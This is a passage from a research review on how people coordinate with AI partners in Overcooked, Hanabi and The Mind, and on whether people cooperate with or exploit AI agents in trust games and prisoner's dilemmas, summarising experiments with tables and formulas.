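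These comments suggest that people can work well with an agent that does not adapt, as long as they can tell what it will do. Participants in Liang and colleagues' study similarly complained about agents that moved onions around for no clear reason, and praised one whose "actions were logical". An agent that adapts to its partner could be harder to work with than one that does not, if its responses are hard to predict. However, none of these studies varied predictability separately from skill, and the papers include only a selection of comments.

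People can also find it hard to tell whether they or the agent adapted. One participant began leaving onions on the counter to save time, saw the agent do the same, and concluded that "it learned about my behavior". But the agent had already finished training. Its network could take into account what had happened earlier in the round, but none of that carried over to the next player.

Using movement logs, Strouse and colleagues found that, on average, people stood still most of the time and used both pots about equally where there were two. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did too, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Favouring one pot could be a handicap. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

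Liang and colleagues found that scores rose from round to round, and took this as evidence that people were adapting. About half of the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked. Since the partner changed every round and the order was random, the rise shows that people got better at the game, or at playing with agents in general, but not whether they were learning the habits of any particular agent.

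People's adjustments also make the agents harder to compare. Liang and colleagues point out that a person can make up for a bad partner by doing the work alone, so two agents may produce similar scores even though one is much more tiring to play with. They therefore asked people to rate the agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, people rated the GAMMA agent trained on human recordings higher than the agent trained directly with a clone, although they scored slightly lower with the GAMMA agent.

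### How a capable agent can hide human learning

McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment comes closest to a long-term record of how people's play changes. Participants played all 20 rounds in Cramped Room with the same partner. Pairs of people improved, while scores with the agent stayed flat even as people took over more of the deliveries.

An invented example shows how the agent's ability to work alone, which McDonald and Gonzalez blame for the flat scores, could hide what a person learns:

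| | Soups served by the agent | Soups served by the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Later rounds | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Cramped Room has only one pot. A person who learns to reach it with a plate just before the agent does serves a soup that the agent would have served a moment later. The person is quicker and now has a regular job, but the score is the same. It rises only if the person speeds up whatever is slowing the pair down, for instance by getting the next three onions into the pot sooner. Two beginners have no expert to cover for them, so almost anything either of them learns raises the score.

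This explanation is probably incomplete. Two copies of the agent served about 7.5 soups per round, substantially more than a person and the agent did together, so someone who had learned to fill the second copy's role should have raised the score. Perhaps 20 rounds were too few to learn this role, or people learned a job they liked instead of the one the agent needed them to do. They seemed to prefer serving soup to loading onions. The bonus of three cents per dish delivered may have encouraged this, since some participants may have thought that only their own deliveries counted.

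The comparison with human pairs is also uneven because both partners are learning, so their score would rise faster even if neither learned anything specific about the other. McDonald and Gonzalez present the experiments as demonstrations of their software rather than as definitive psychology.

A second demonstration, in Slime Volleyball, has a related problem. In this simple video game, two players try to keep a ball off their own side of the court. Twenty people played 30 points each against an agent, and 11 pairs of people played each other. Neither group improved much. Rallies against the agent lasted longer because the agent reliably returned the ball. Rally length, like the number of soups, depends on both players, so a strong agent raises it whatever the person does.

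Researchers could test for hidden learning by giving people a different task before and after their time with the agent, such as cooking alone or with an untrained partner, where nobody can make up for what they can't do. To find out whether people have also learned this agent's habits, researchers would need a second group that had practised with a different agent, as in the subtraction described earlier.

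### How long people spend with each partner

People in these experiments adjust their movements to an agent's routes and take the roles it leaves open, but they usually have only about a minute to do so. The table shows how much time the main studies allowed.

| Study | People playing with agents | Time with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Five one-minute rounds, each in a different kitchen |
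| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | About four one-minute rounds, never twice in the same kitchen |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | One one-minute round |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 | One round |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | One round of 200 timesteps |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 23 | 20 rounds in the same kitchen |

Even participants who met an agent several times had little chance to use what they had learned. In Carroll and colleagues' study, each kitchen had a separately trained network, so a habit someone noticed in one kitchen might be gone in the next. Changing partners often helps researchers rank agents, because they can compare several agents on the same people and measure how well each does with a stranger. But it also means that participants are measured when they know the agent least. A self-play agent with rigid habits might look much better after an hour, once its partner had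 learned to stay out of its way.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lengthened the round to four minutes instead, partly so that the researchers could see the team adapt within a single game. Each person played with three agents. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people play 32 rounds, in runs of eight with the same agent. One agent used earlier rounds to adjust to the person. Participants noticed it improving, and half of them preferred it to the others. But they were also getting used to the agent, so some of the improvement they noticed may have been their own. Eight rounds with an agent that cannot change would be a cleaner test, since any improvement would have to come from the person.

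## Conventions without conversation in Hanabi and The Mind

Cooks in Overcooked can see what their partner is doing and work around it. In the card games Hanabi and The Mind, each player needs information that only the partner has, and the rules severely limit how they can share it. Partners have to settle on what a hint or a pause means without discussing it. An agent that has learned its conventions by playing with copies of itself can be very hard for a person to play with.

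### What a hint means

Two-player Hanabi uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card they add, so a perfect game earns 25. Each player holds five cards that only the partner can see.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The pair starts with eight hints and gets one back by discarding a card or completing a pile. Playing a card that does not fit on any pile is a mistake, and the third mistake ends the game.

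*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives an example of how much players can infer from a hint. If the players have started some piles but not others, and one of them is told "your leftmost card is a two", most people would assume that the card is playable, although the hint did not mention its colour.

Suppose the red and blue piles each have a 1, the other piles are empty, and the player can't see any other 2s. Four of the ten 2s in the deck are red or blue, so if the player takes the hint literally, the card has a 40% chance of being playable. But suppose the player expects a partner to point out a 2 four times as often when it is playable as when it is not. The chance is then:

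$$\frac{0.4 \times 4}{0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 0.73$$

The increase from 40% to 73% comes entirely from the player's assumptions about the partner. If the partner gives hints for other reasons, the player will be far too confident.

People can arrive at a convention like this without agreeing on it, as *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) points out. But players have to arrange a convention beforehand if it ties a colour to an unrelated card. The self-play agents mentioned earlier used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. Suppose one of them hints "red" to a person whose only red card is a 4 and whose newest card is a blue 2. The person assumes the hint is about the red card and mistakenly plays the 4, when the hint meant that the blue 2 was playable.

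Separately trained agents confuse each other in the same way. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a self-play agent that hinted one colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. Another agent trained by the same method took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Agents trained this way averaged 24 points with their training partners and 2.5 with agents from other training runs.

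### Two ways to prevent a private code

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ten-lever version of the lever game. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Two copies that train together can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. But an agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one. When the two are paired, they match about one time in nine and earn an average of about 0.11 points. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, which both can find without having met because it is the only one with a different payoff. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it, because copies that train together can always earn more with another lever.

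Their remedy, Other-Play, changes what the agent tries to maximise during training. If $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the average score when the two players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$, the two objectives are:

$$\text{self-play: } \max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2) \qquad\qquad \text{Other-Play: } \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

Here $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both give 1 point, and $\Phi$ is the set of all such relabellings. The agent practises with a copy of itself whose labels change at random. Always choosing "lever 3" then earns only 0.11 points on average, because the copy's lever 3 could be any of the nine 1-point levers. Choosing the 0.9-point lever still earns 0.9, because no other lever gives the same score and so its label never changes.

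Other-Play, a training method, shuffles the colours in Hanabi separately for each player. One copy of the agent may then see "green" when the other says "red", so the two can't use red as a code for the newest card. Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable.

Shuffling the colours cannot remove a code that treats them all alike. One Other-Play agent, for example, used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". People can also coordinate through shared associations, which the lever game leaves out. If the levers were numbered or stood in a row, two people might both choose the first one. Hu and colleagues mention the puzzle of where to meet a friend in New York City without having agreed on a place, which people solve by choosing somewhere that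 stands out to both. Other-Play assumes that players share no such associations, so *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) restates the problem as "label-free coordination".

Hu, Lerer and colleagues followed this in 2021 with off-belief learning, which changes how the agent interprets its partner's actions. During training, the agent treats each past action as if a simple base policy had produced it, such as one that moves at random. A random player is no more likely to point out a 2 when it is playable than when it isn't, so in the earlier example the agent would put the chance that the card is playable at 40%, whatever its partner was trying to convey. Because the receiver ignores any intended meaning, the copies can't develop a code.

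Taken this far, the method also removes conventions that people find useful. Researchers therefore repeat the training in levels, using the agent from one level as the base policy for the next, as Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) describe in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. A first-level agent has good reason to hint at playable cards, because the literal information alone helps its partner play them. A second-level agent can then treat a hint as a sign that the card is playable, much as a person would.

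### How people play with these agents and what they think of them

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, and knew nothing about either agent. They averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play. Mistakes ended 45% of the Other-Play games early and 85% of the self-play games.

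This self-play agent was a stronger version that had averaged about 21 points with agents from other training runs, yet it scored only 9.15 with people. An agent can therefore coordinate well with unfamiliar agents and still do badly with humans.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment comparing Other-Play with SmartBot, the strongest rule-based Hanabi agent at the time. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better.

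Participants' answers clearly favored one agent on every question except which agent required more mental effort. Comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes required little effort because people had given up on working with it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant said.

Scoring well with an agent did not necessarily make people prefer it. Three participants scored 24 in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had earned 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot.

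The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play worse than the ten novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. Experienced players also often agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards, but they can't do either with Other-Play. Its training also assumes a partner that has trained to play with strangers.

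People scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first. Since they changed partners between the sets, the improvement probably reflects growing familiarity with Hanabi, the interface or artificial partners in general. Scores also tended to rise over the three games with the same agent, but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). This trend is more relevant to whether people adapt to a specific partner, though general practice could also explain it.

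The two agents in the 2021 study differed in much more than how they were made, so the result doesn't show that people dislike learned partners. In the 2025 experiment, which had 241 participants, Siu and colleagues found that off-belief agents, which are also learned, earned some of the highest ratings. People may simply dislike hints they can't interpret, and off-belief training builds on what hints literally mean.

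People in the 2025 experiment also rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally, so the earlier preference may not be general. The 2021 experiment was small, and most of its participants were experienced players, the group that disliked Other-Play most. As in 2021, a good score did not guarantee a good rating. An agent's score predicted its rating only weakly, and measures such as how well the agent played with other agents were better predictors.

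Agents that people like can also score poorly with them. In a 2021 contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents, including an off-belief agent. The winner averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than the off-belief agent. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes how Kantack developed the winner. He first made a model of his own play from only 376 of his decisions, and it chose the same move as he had 64% of the time. He then trained the agent to score well with this model.

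The model gave the agent experience with a human convention, in which a hint that singles out one card usually means that the card is playable. Human players often keep a 5 because discarding it rules out a perfect score, but Kantack's agent learned to discard 5s whose piles were unlikely to get that far, which made room for cards it could play sooner. An agent can apparently depart from human habits and still help a person, as long as its hints make sense.

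### What human proxies can stand in for

Experiments with people take time. In the 2021 comparison of SmartBot and Other-Play, each participant needed one and a half to two and a half hours. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer human proxies, which are programs that stand in for human players. Any research team can test an agent with the proxies for 1,000 games. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent specifically to play with them.

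The researchers first trained clones on 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live and a smaller set of three-player games. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then let the clones practise by self-play, but penalised them for moving too far from the choices a clone would make. The finished proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. They predicted human moves slightly less well than the clones did (63% correct, compared with 66% and 71%), but gave hints about as often as people did.

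The table shows how other agents scored with the two-player proxies. A lost game counts as zero.

| Agent | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Another proxy | 22.8 | 23 |
| Agent trained with a clone of all the recorded games | 22.6 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | 22 |
| Agent trained with a clone of the 1,858 publicly released games | 19.4 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 16 |
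| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 |

Off-belief learning did well although it used no human data. Fictitious Co-Play was far behind, although people did well with it in DeepMind's Overcooked study. Other-Play's average was much lower than its median because many of its games went well but others failed completely. Two people who each played only one or two games with it could therefore form very different impressions.

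The off-belief agent averaged 21.0 with these proxies but only about 12.5 with the people in the Johns Hopkins contest. The versions of the agent and the scoring may have differed, so the scores are not directly comparable. The proxies also imitate a different group of people from those in the contest: enthusiasts who use the H-Group conventions, a large collection of techniques that players on hanab.live learn and combine. A proxy is a reasonable stand-in for one of these enthusiasts meeting an unfamiliar partner, but a poor one for a casual player who does not know the conventions.

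Even how well people play on the website is uncertain. The publicly released two-player games average 23.4 points, while Kantack cites an average of 17 for pairs on the same site. None of the released games scored below 13, so none counts as a loss under the challenge's scoring. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already warned that online players often abandon a game once they can no longer get a perfect score, which biases the records.

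The proxies can respond to what their partner does during a game but, like the Overcooked proxies, don't learn from one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues say they still need to test the proxies in games with people.

The experiments with real people also left little time for learning. In Hu and colleagues' study, the 2021 comparison with SmartBot and the Johns Hopkins contest, people played at most three games with each agent, and they might need many more to work out a colour code.

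### Timing as the only signal in The Mind

In The Mind, players can't even give hints. Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, had 150 people play a simplified version, each with one of five artificial partners. At level 1, each player gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 100. Each later level uses a fresh deck and gives each player one more card, up to ten at level 10.

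In The Mind, players have to put down all their cards in ascending order without taking turns, communicating or seeing each other's cards. If a player puts down a card too early, the game counts an error and automatically plays the partner's lower cards.

In The Mind, the only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. A long wait suggests a high card, but what counts as long depends on the player's tempo, the number of seconds they allow for each step between card numbers. No tempo is correct in itself, so a shared tempo is a convention, like two players choosing the same one of two equally good levers.

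A partner with the linear strategy multiplies the tempo by the gap between its lowest card and the last card played. If $\tau$ is the tempo, $a$ its lowest card and $c$ the last card, it plays after:

$$t = \tau (a - c)$$

The researchers set the tempo to 0.5 seconds, so a partner that holds 50 when the last card was 20 waits 15 seconds. Two linear players with the same tempo never make a mistake. If their tempos differ, the faster player may play a high card before the slower one plays a lower card.

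A partner with the Bayesian strategy treats the other player's silence as evidence. It starts by assuming that every unseen card is equally likely to be in the other player's hand. As time passes, low cards become less likely, because the other player would probably have played them by now. The probability that the other player's lowest card $B$ is $k$, after $t$ seconds of silence, is:

$$P(B = k \mid \text{silence until } t) \;\propto\; e^{-\left(\frac{t}{\tau (k-c)}\right)^2} P(B = k)$$

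The partner plays as soon as it is 85% sure that its own card is lower. At level 1, before anyone has played, the two strategies lead to these waiting times:

| Partner's card | Linear strategy | Bayesian strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 seconds | Plays immediately |
| 50 | 25 seconds | About 22 seconds |
| 80 | 40 seconds | About 75 seconds |

The Bayesian partner plays a 10 immediately because 90 of the other 99 cards are higher, so it already assigns a 91% probability to holding the lower card. It plays an 80 only after a long silence, because just 20 of the others are higher.

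Each strategy came in two versions, with and without tempo calibration. A calibrated partner adjusts its tempo after every card that either player puts down:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,\tau_{\text{old}} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{seconds waited}}{\text{gap between the cards}}$$

If a person takes 16 seconds to play a 40 after a 20, they have waited 0.8 seconds per step. The partner's tempo then changes from 0.5 to 0.59 seconds per step (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8). The fifth partner used none of this and decided at random every second whether to play.

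### How people adjusted their timing

As a game progressed through its 110 cards, pairs played a larger share of them without an error. This happened with all five partners, and the rise was clearly significant with the uncalibrated linear partner (p < 0.01). People also tended to play faster over time with the Bayesian partners, but neither trend was statistically significant.

The improvement with a calibrated partner could have come from the partner adjusting to the person. To check this, Yang and colleagues counted each player's errors separately in the first and last thirds of that player's cards, and did the same for OpenAI's GPT-6.

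| Player and partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|
| People with the calibrated linear partner | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People with the calibrated Bayesian partner | 14.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-6 with the calibrated linear partner | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 with the calibrated Bayesian partner | 10.0% | 7.2% |

The partners' own error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points when they played with people, so most of the improvement came from the people. They may have been learning the partner's tempo or getting better at the game in general. The success rate rose even with the random partner, which has no tempo to learn, and this suggests that general practice contributed. Easier cards in the later levels are a less likely explanation, because the AI models played the same sets of hands and did not improve as consistently.

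No group of AI models improved with all five partners, although the best ones matched or beat people's overall success rate. Some text-based models finished faster than people, but their times are simulated, because the researchers prompted them at each step to either play or wait. Models that used the same screen as the human participants could match their success rate but took much longer.

Comparing people and models on learning is less fair than comparing them on success. GPT-6 made fewer errors with the linear partner at the start than people did at the end, so it had less room to improve. The prompt for the text-based models also listed only the five most recent plays, which gave them little to learn from. The models that played on screen are a better comparison, but unlike people, they did not improve consistently either.

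The researchers also tested which strategy best described each player's timing. Waiting the same average time regardless of the cards best described people who played with the random partner or the uncalibrated linear one. A Bayesian strategy best described people who played with the other partners. The models tended to follow the same strategy with every partner.

This is some evidence that people adapted their play to their partner, but there may also be too few long waits with a fast partner to detect a more complex strategy. One participant wrote that the partner "was pretty fast, so I didn't really have time to use strategy".

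Yang and colleagues paired people only with agents, because with two people they could not have told who was adapting to whom. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether two people would reach a shared tempo faster than a person and an agent. Some participants tried to change their partner's timing as well as their own. One "tried to get my partner to slow down by pausing between cards", which could have had a lasting effect only on a calibrated partner.

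## Cooperation with and exploitation of AI in social dilemmas

Partners in Overcooked, Hanabi and The Mind share a score, so no player gains by failing to cooperate with an agent. In a social dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to act selfishly or has reason to fear that the other will. People who cooperate less with a machine than with a person may doubt that the machine will cooperate, or expect it to and feel free to take advantage. The difference matters to designers because proof that an agent always cooperates would reassure people who doubt it but also encourage people who want to exploit it.

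### How one-off games separate mistrust from exploitation

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested the two explanations with games that people played only once. They recruited participants in the United States through an online marketplace for paid tasks and told them whether the other player was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position. Participants also predicted what the other player would do.

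In their trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Second players chose the even split 75% of the time with a person and 34% of the time with an AI. Mistrust can't explain this difference, because second players already knew that their partner had cooperated by letting them decide. They had also expected cooperation about equally often from people (79%) and AI (83%).

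In three other games, both players chose at the same time. The table shows the points the participant earned, each worth two cents.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the participant defects | Only the participant cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Chicken | 70 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more points, so people could cooperate less either because they mistrust their partner or because they want to exploit it. In Chicken, people who expect their partner to defect should cooperate, because this earns them 20 points instead of 0. Mistrust of AI would make them more cooperative with it. In the Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperative partner earns 50 points less than cooperating, so people have nothing to gain from exploitation, but those who mistrust their partner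 should defect to be sure of 50 points.

| Participant's position | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the trust game | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
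| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People cooperated less with AI than with humans when they could gain by exploiting their partner's cooperation. The difference was small or absent when they couldn't, as in the Stag Hunt or when they moved first in the trust game. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%. Karpus and colleagues call this "algorithm exploitation", meaning that people expect an AI to cooperate and take advantage of it more readily than of an equally cooperative human.

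The Stag Hunt results also help rule out a simple wish to beat the AI as a motive. People could have defected against a cooperative AI and won by 50 points to 0, but few gave up half their earnings to do so.

The evidence that people cooperated less with AI is much stronger for the trust game than for the other two games that showed this difference. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.028 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken. Two-sided tests on the same data give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in the trust game is large enough to be clearly significant with either test.

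In follow-up experiments, the researchers changed how they described the AI. The 422 people who played the trust game still exploited it, whether it earned money for an institution or the instructions did not describe its reasoning. In Chicken, people cooperated more than before, which the researchers attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

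First players in the trust game may cooperate only because they hope to earn 70 points instead of 30, so second players may not see this as kindness. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed another game, in which the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake with nothing to gain. The participant can then share four stars, worth 50 cents each, equally or keep them all. Participants shared with 43% of kind humans and 22% of kind AIs. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

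One possible reason is that people see another person's cooperation as a sacrifice that deserves one in return, but see a machine's cooperation as just what it was built to do. Karpus and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

### A smaller gap in Japan

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. They translated the original instructions and compared the results with the earlier American ones.

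| | United States, with a person | United States, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second players who cooperated in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Participants who cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Neither gap in Japan was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that people there never exploit AI. If a gap of the size observed across the two games exists in Japan, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it. There is stronger evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although this difference was significant in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

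Guilt followed a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants reported similar guilt in both cases, with an average of 2.5 for exploiting an AI.

Guilt may have restrained the Japanese players, but the study can't establish this because the researchers measured guilt only after people had seen the result, and this comparison covers only those who had exploited their partner. People who expected to feel very guilty may have cooperated and so been left out of the comparison. Karpus and colleagues say that concern about reputation, or the thought of a human who might benefit from the AI's points, might also explain the difference.

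### When a real person receives the AI's earnings

The AI's points in the original American games and in Japan benefited nobody, so exploiting it did no material harm. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports an experiment that varied who received a machine's earnings. When the money went to the machine or to nobody, participants mostly stopped caring about fairness. A large fraction still cared, but only when a person received the machine's earnings.

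Dvorak and colleagues gave people this reason to care, since ChatGPT decided on behalf of another participant who kept the money. People still trusted and cooperated less when ChatGPT was deciding, as described earlier, and other choices shifted too:

| Participant's choice | Partner decides in person | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Money returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
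| Picked the most popular option in the coordination game | 69% | 60% |
| Money offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game | 4.12 | 4.17 |

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide the money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In the coordination game, each player chooses one of five planets, and both earn more if their choices match.

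Exploitation can't explain the drop in the Stag Hunt or the coordination game, because in those games nobody profits from letting down a cooperative partner. People seem to have been unsure what ChatGPT would do. In a questionnaire, they rated AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They also said they cared less about equality when AI was deciding, which could explain why they returned less money in the trust game. Mistrust and a weaker sense of obligation probably both made people less cooperative with AI.

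The doubts were mistaken in the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated, but more justified in the coordination game, where it rarely picked the planet that most people chose. Participants could not learn this because they saw no results between games.

People who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not. Dvorak and colleagues also let some participants personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Their partners treated the personalised version no better than the standard one. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, so people's expectations may have changed since.

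### Why unconditional kindness may not earn cooperation

An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit, so a less generous agent might win more cooperation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested three versions of GPT-4 with university students in China. The researchers instructed one version to help its partner, another to pursue only its own interest, and a third to be fair, balancing both players' interests with a slight preference for its own. They did not tell any version to cooperate, defect or keep a promise.

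The experiment had 1,152 participants, but the main results come from those who knew whether they were playing with people or with "intelligent machines". Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. Before each round, the two players exchanged messages twice.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, but significantly less with the helpful and selfish ones. The helpful agents kept their promises and almost always cooperated. Participants rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, so people can evidently like and trust an agent and still take advantage of it.

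The fair agents sometimes broke a promise to cooperate. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship between the agents' broken promises and people's cooperation. If $x$ is the share of promises that an agent broke, the part of the curve that depends on $x$ is:

$$2.87x - 9.65x^2 + 5.96x^3$$

Its slope is zero at the peak, so:

$$2.87 - 19.3x + 17.88x^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.18$$

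People cooperated most when agents broke about 18% of their promises, and less as agents broke more of them. This doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation, because the curve combines all three kinds of agent. Those that never broke a promise were mostly the helpful ones, which also wrote different messages. Something else about the fair agents may have made people cooperate.

One possibility is that people expected others to cooperate with them. Participants could earn a bonus by guessing how often other people in the same condition had cooperated, and those who met fair agents gave the highest estimates. Those who met helpful agents were split between thinking others would return the kindness and thinking others would exploit it. Of the beliefs in the questionnaire, the belief about how often others cooperated was most strongly related to how much a person cooperated. But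 people answered after making their own choices, which may have influenced what they thought others did.

Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents seem more like people, who tend to cooperate but stop if others do not. This is plausible, but they did not vary retaliation separately from the rest of the agents' behaviour.

Another experiment kept the partner's behaviour fixed and changed only its description. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 2,053 Americans play ten silent rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a program described to them as either a bot or a human. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat.

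People cooperated less if they thought they were playing a bot rather than a person. When the partner always cooperated, this difference widened over the ten rounds. It did not widen significantly when the partner played tit-for-tat, which answers each defection with a defection. This fits the idea that people learn to exploit a partner that won't retaliate, and do so sooner if they think it is a bot.

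People still cooperated more with a partner that always cooperated than with one that chose at random. They also didn't always treat bots worse. By the seventh round, they were cooperating more with an always-defecting bot than with an always-defecting "human". Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to get the bot to cooperate, or may have been more tolerant of selfish behavior from a machine.

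### Talking to a machine in repeated games

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did before. People may not realize this when their partner is a computer. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* (2018) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated less with a computer than with a person. The computer played tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds, but some players said afterwards that they thought its choices were random and that they could influence another person's choices but not the computer's.

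Talking could correct this misunderstanding. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues added messages to S++, the learning algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used to test the effect of revealing a bot's identity. S++ sets aside the strategies that can't reach its target payoff, follows one of the rest for several rounds, and then adjusts the target towards what it has earned.

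S#, the version with messages, also gives priority to strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. It announces its plans in ready-made phrases based on the strategy it is about to follow. People also chose from a fixed set of messages.

In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Pairs of S# cooperated even more often, because they usually kept their word and continued to cooperate once both had started. Many people did neither, and Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if people had done both. The participants did not know whether their partner was a machine, so the study can't show whether messages overcome reluctance to cooperate with machines.

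### What retaliation is worth

Anwar and Georgalos told participants when their partner was a chatbot. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other player gets nothing. The chance of another round is always 0.8.

Suppose the agent cooperates until the person defects and then never cooperates again. A person who always cooperates expects to earn:

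$$30 + 0.8 \times 30 + 0.8^2 \times 30 + \dots = \frac{30}{1-0.8} = 150$$

A person who always defects gets 37 points in the first round and 17 in every later one:

$$37 + \frac{0.8 \times 17}{1-0.8} = 37 + 68 = 105$$

Defecting therefore gains 7 points immediately but loses 45 overall. If the agent cooperated in every round instead of retaliating, defecting forever would earn 37/(1 − 0.8) = 185 points, 35 more than cooperating.

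Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but defecting still lowers a person's score. A person who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 37 points, then nothing while the agent retaliates, and then 30 in each later round. The total is 37 + 0 + 0.64 × 150 = 133 points, 17 fewer than the person would get by cooperating throughout.

People don't need to be very confident in the agent for cooperation to be worth trying. If the agent defects from the start, a person who cooperates in the first round and then defects loses 17 points compared with always defecting. If the agent cooperates until it meets a defection, cooperating gains 45. Cooperation is the better choice if the probability $p$ of meeting the cooperative agent satisfies:

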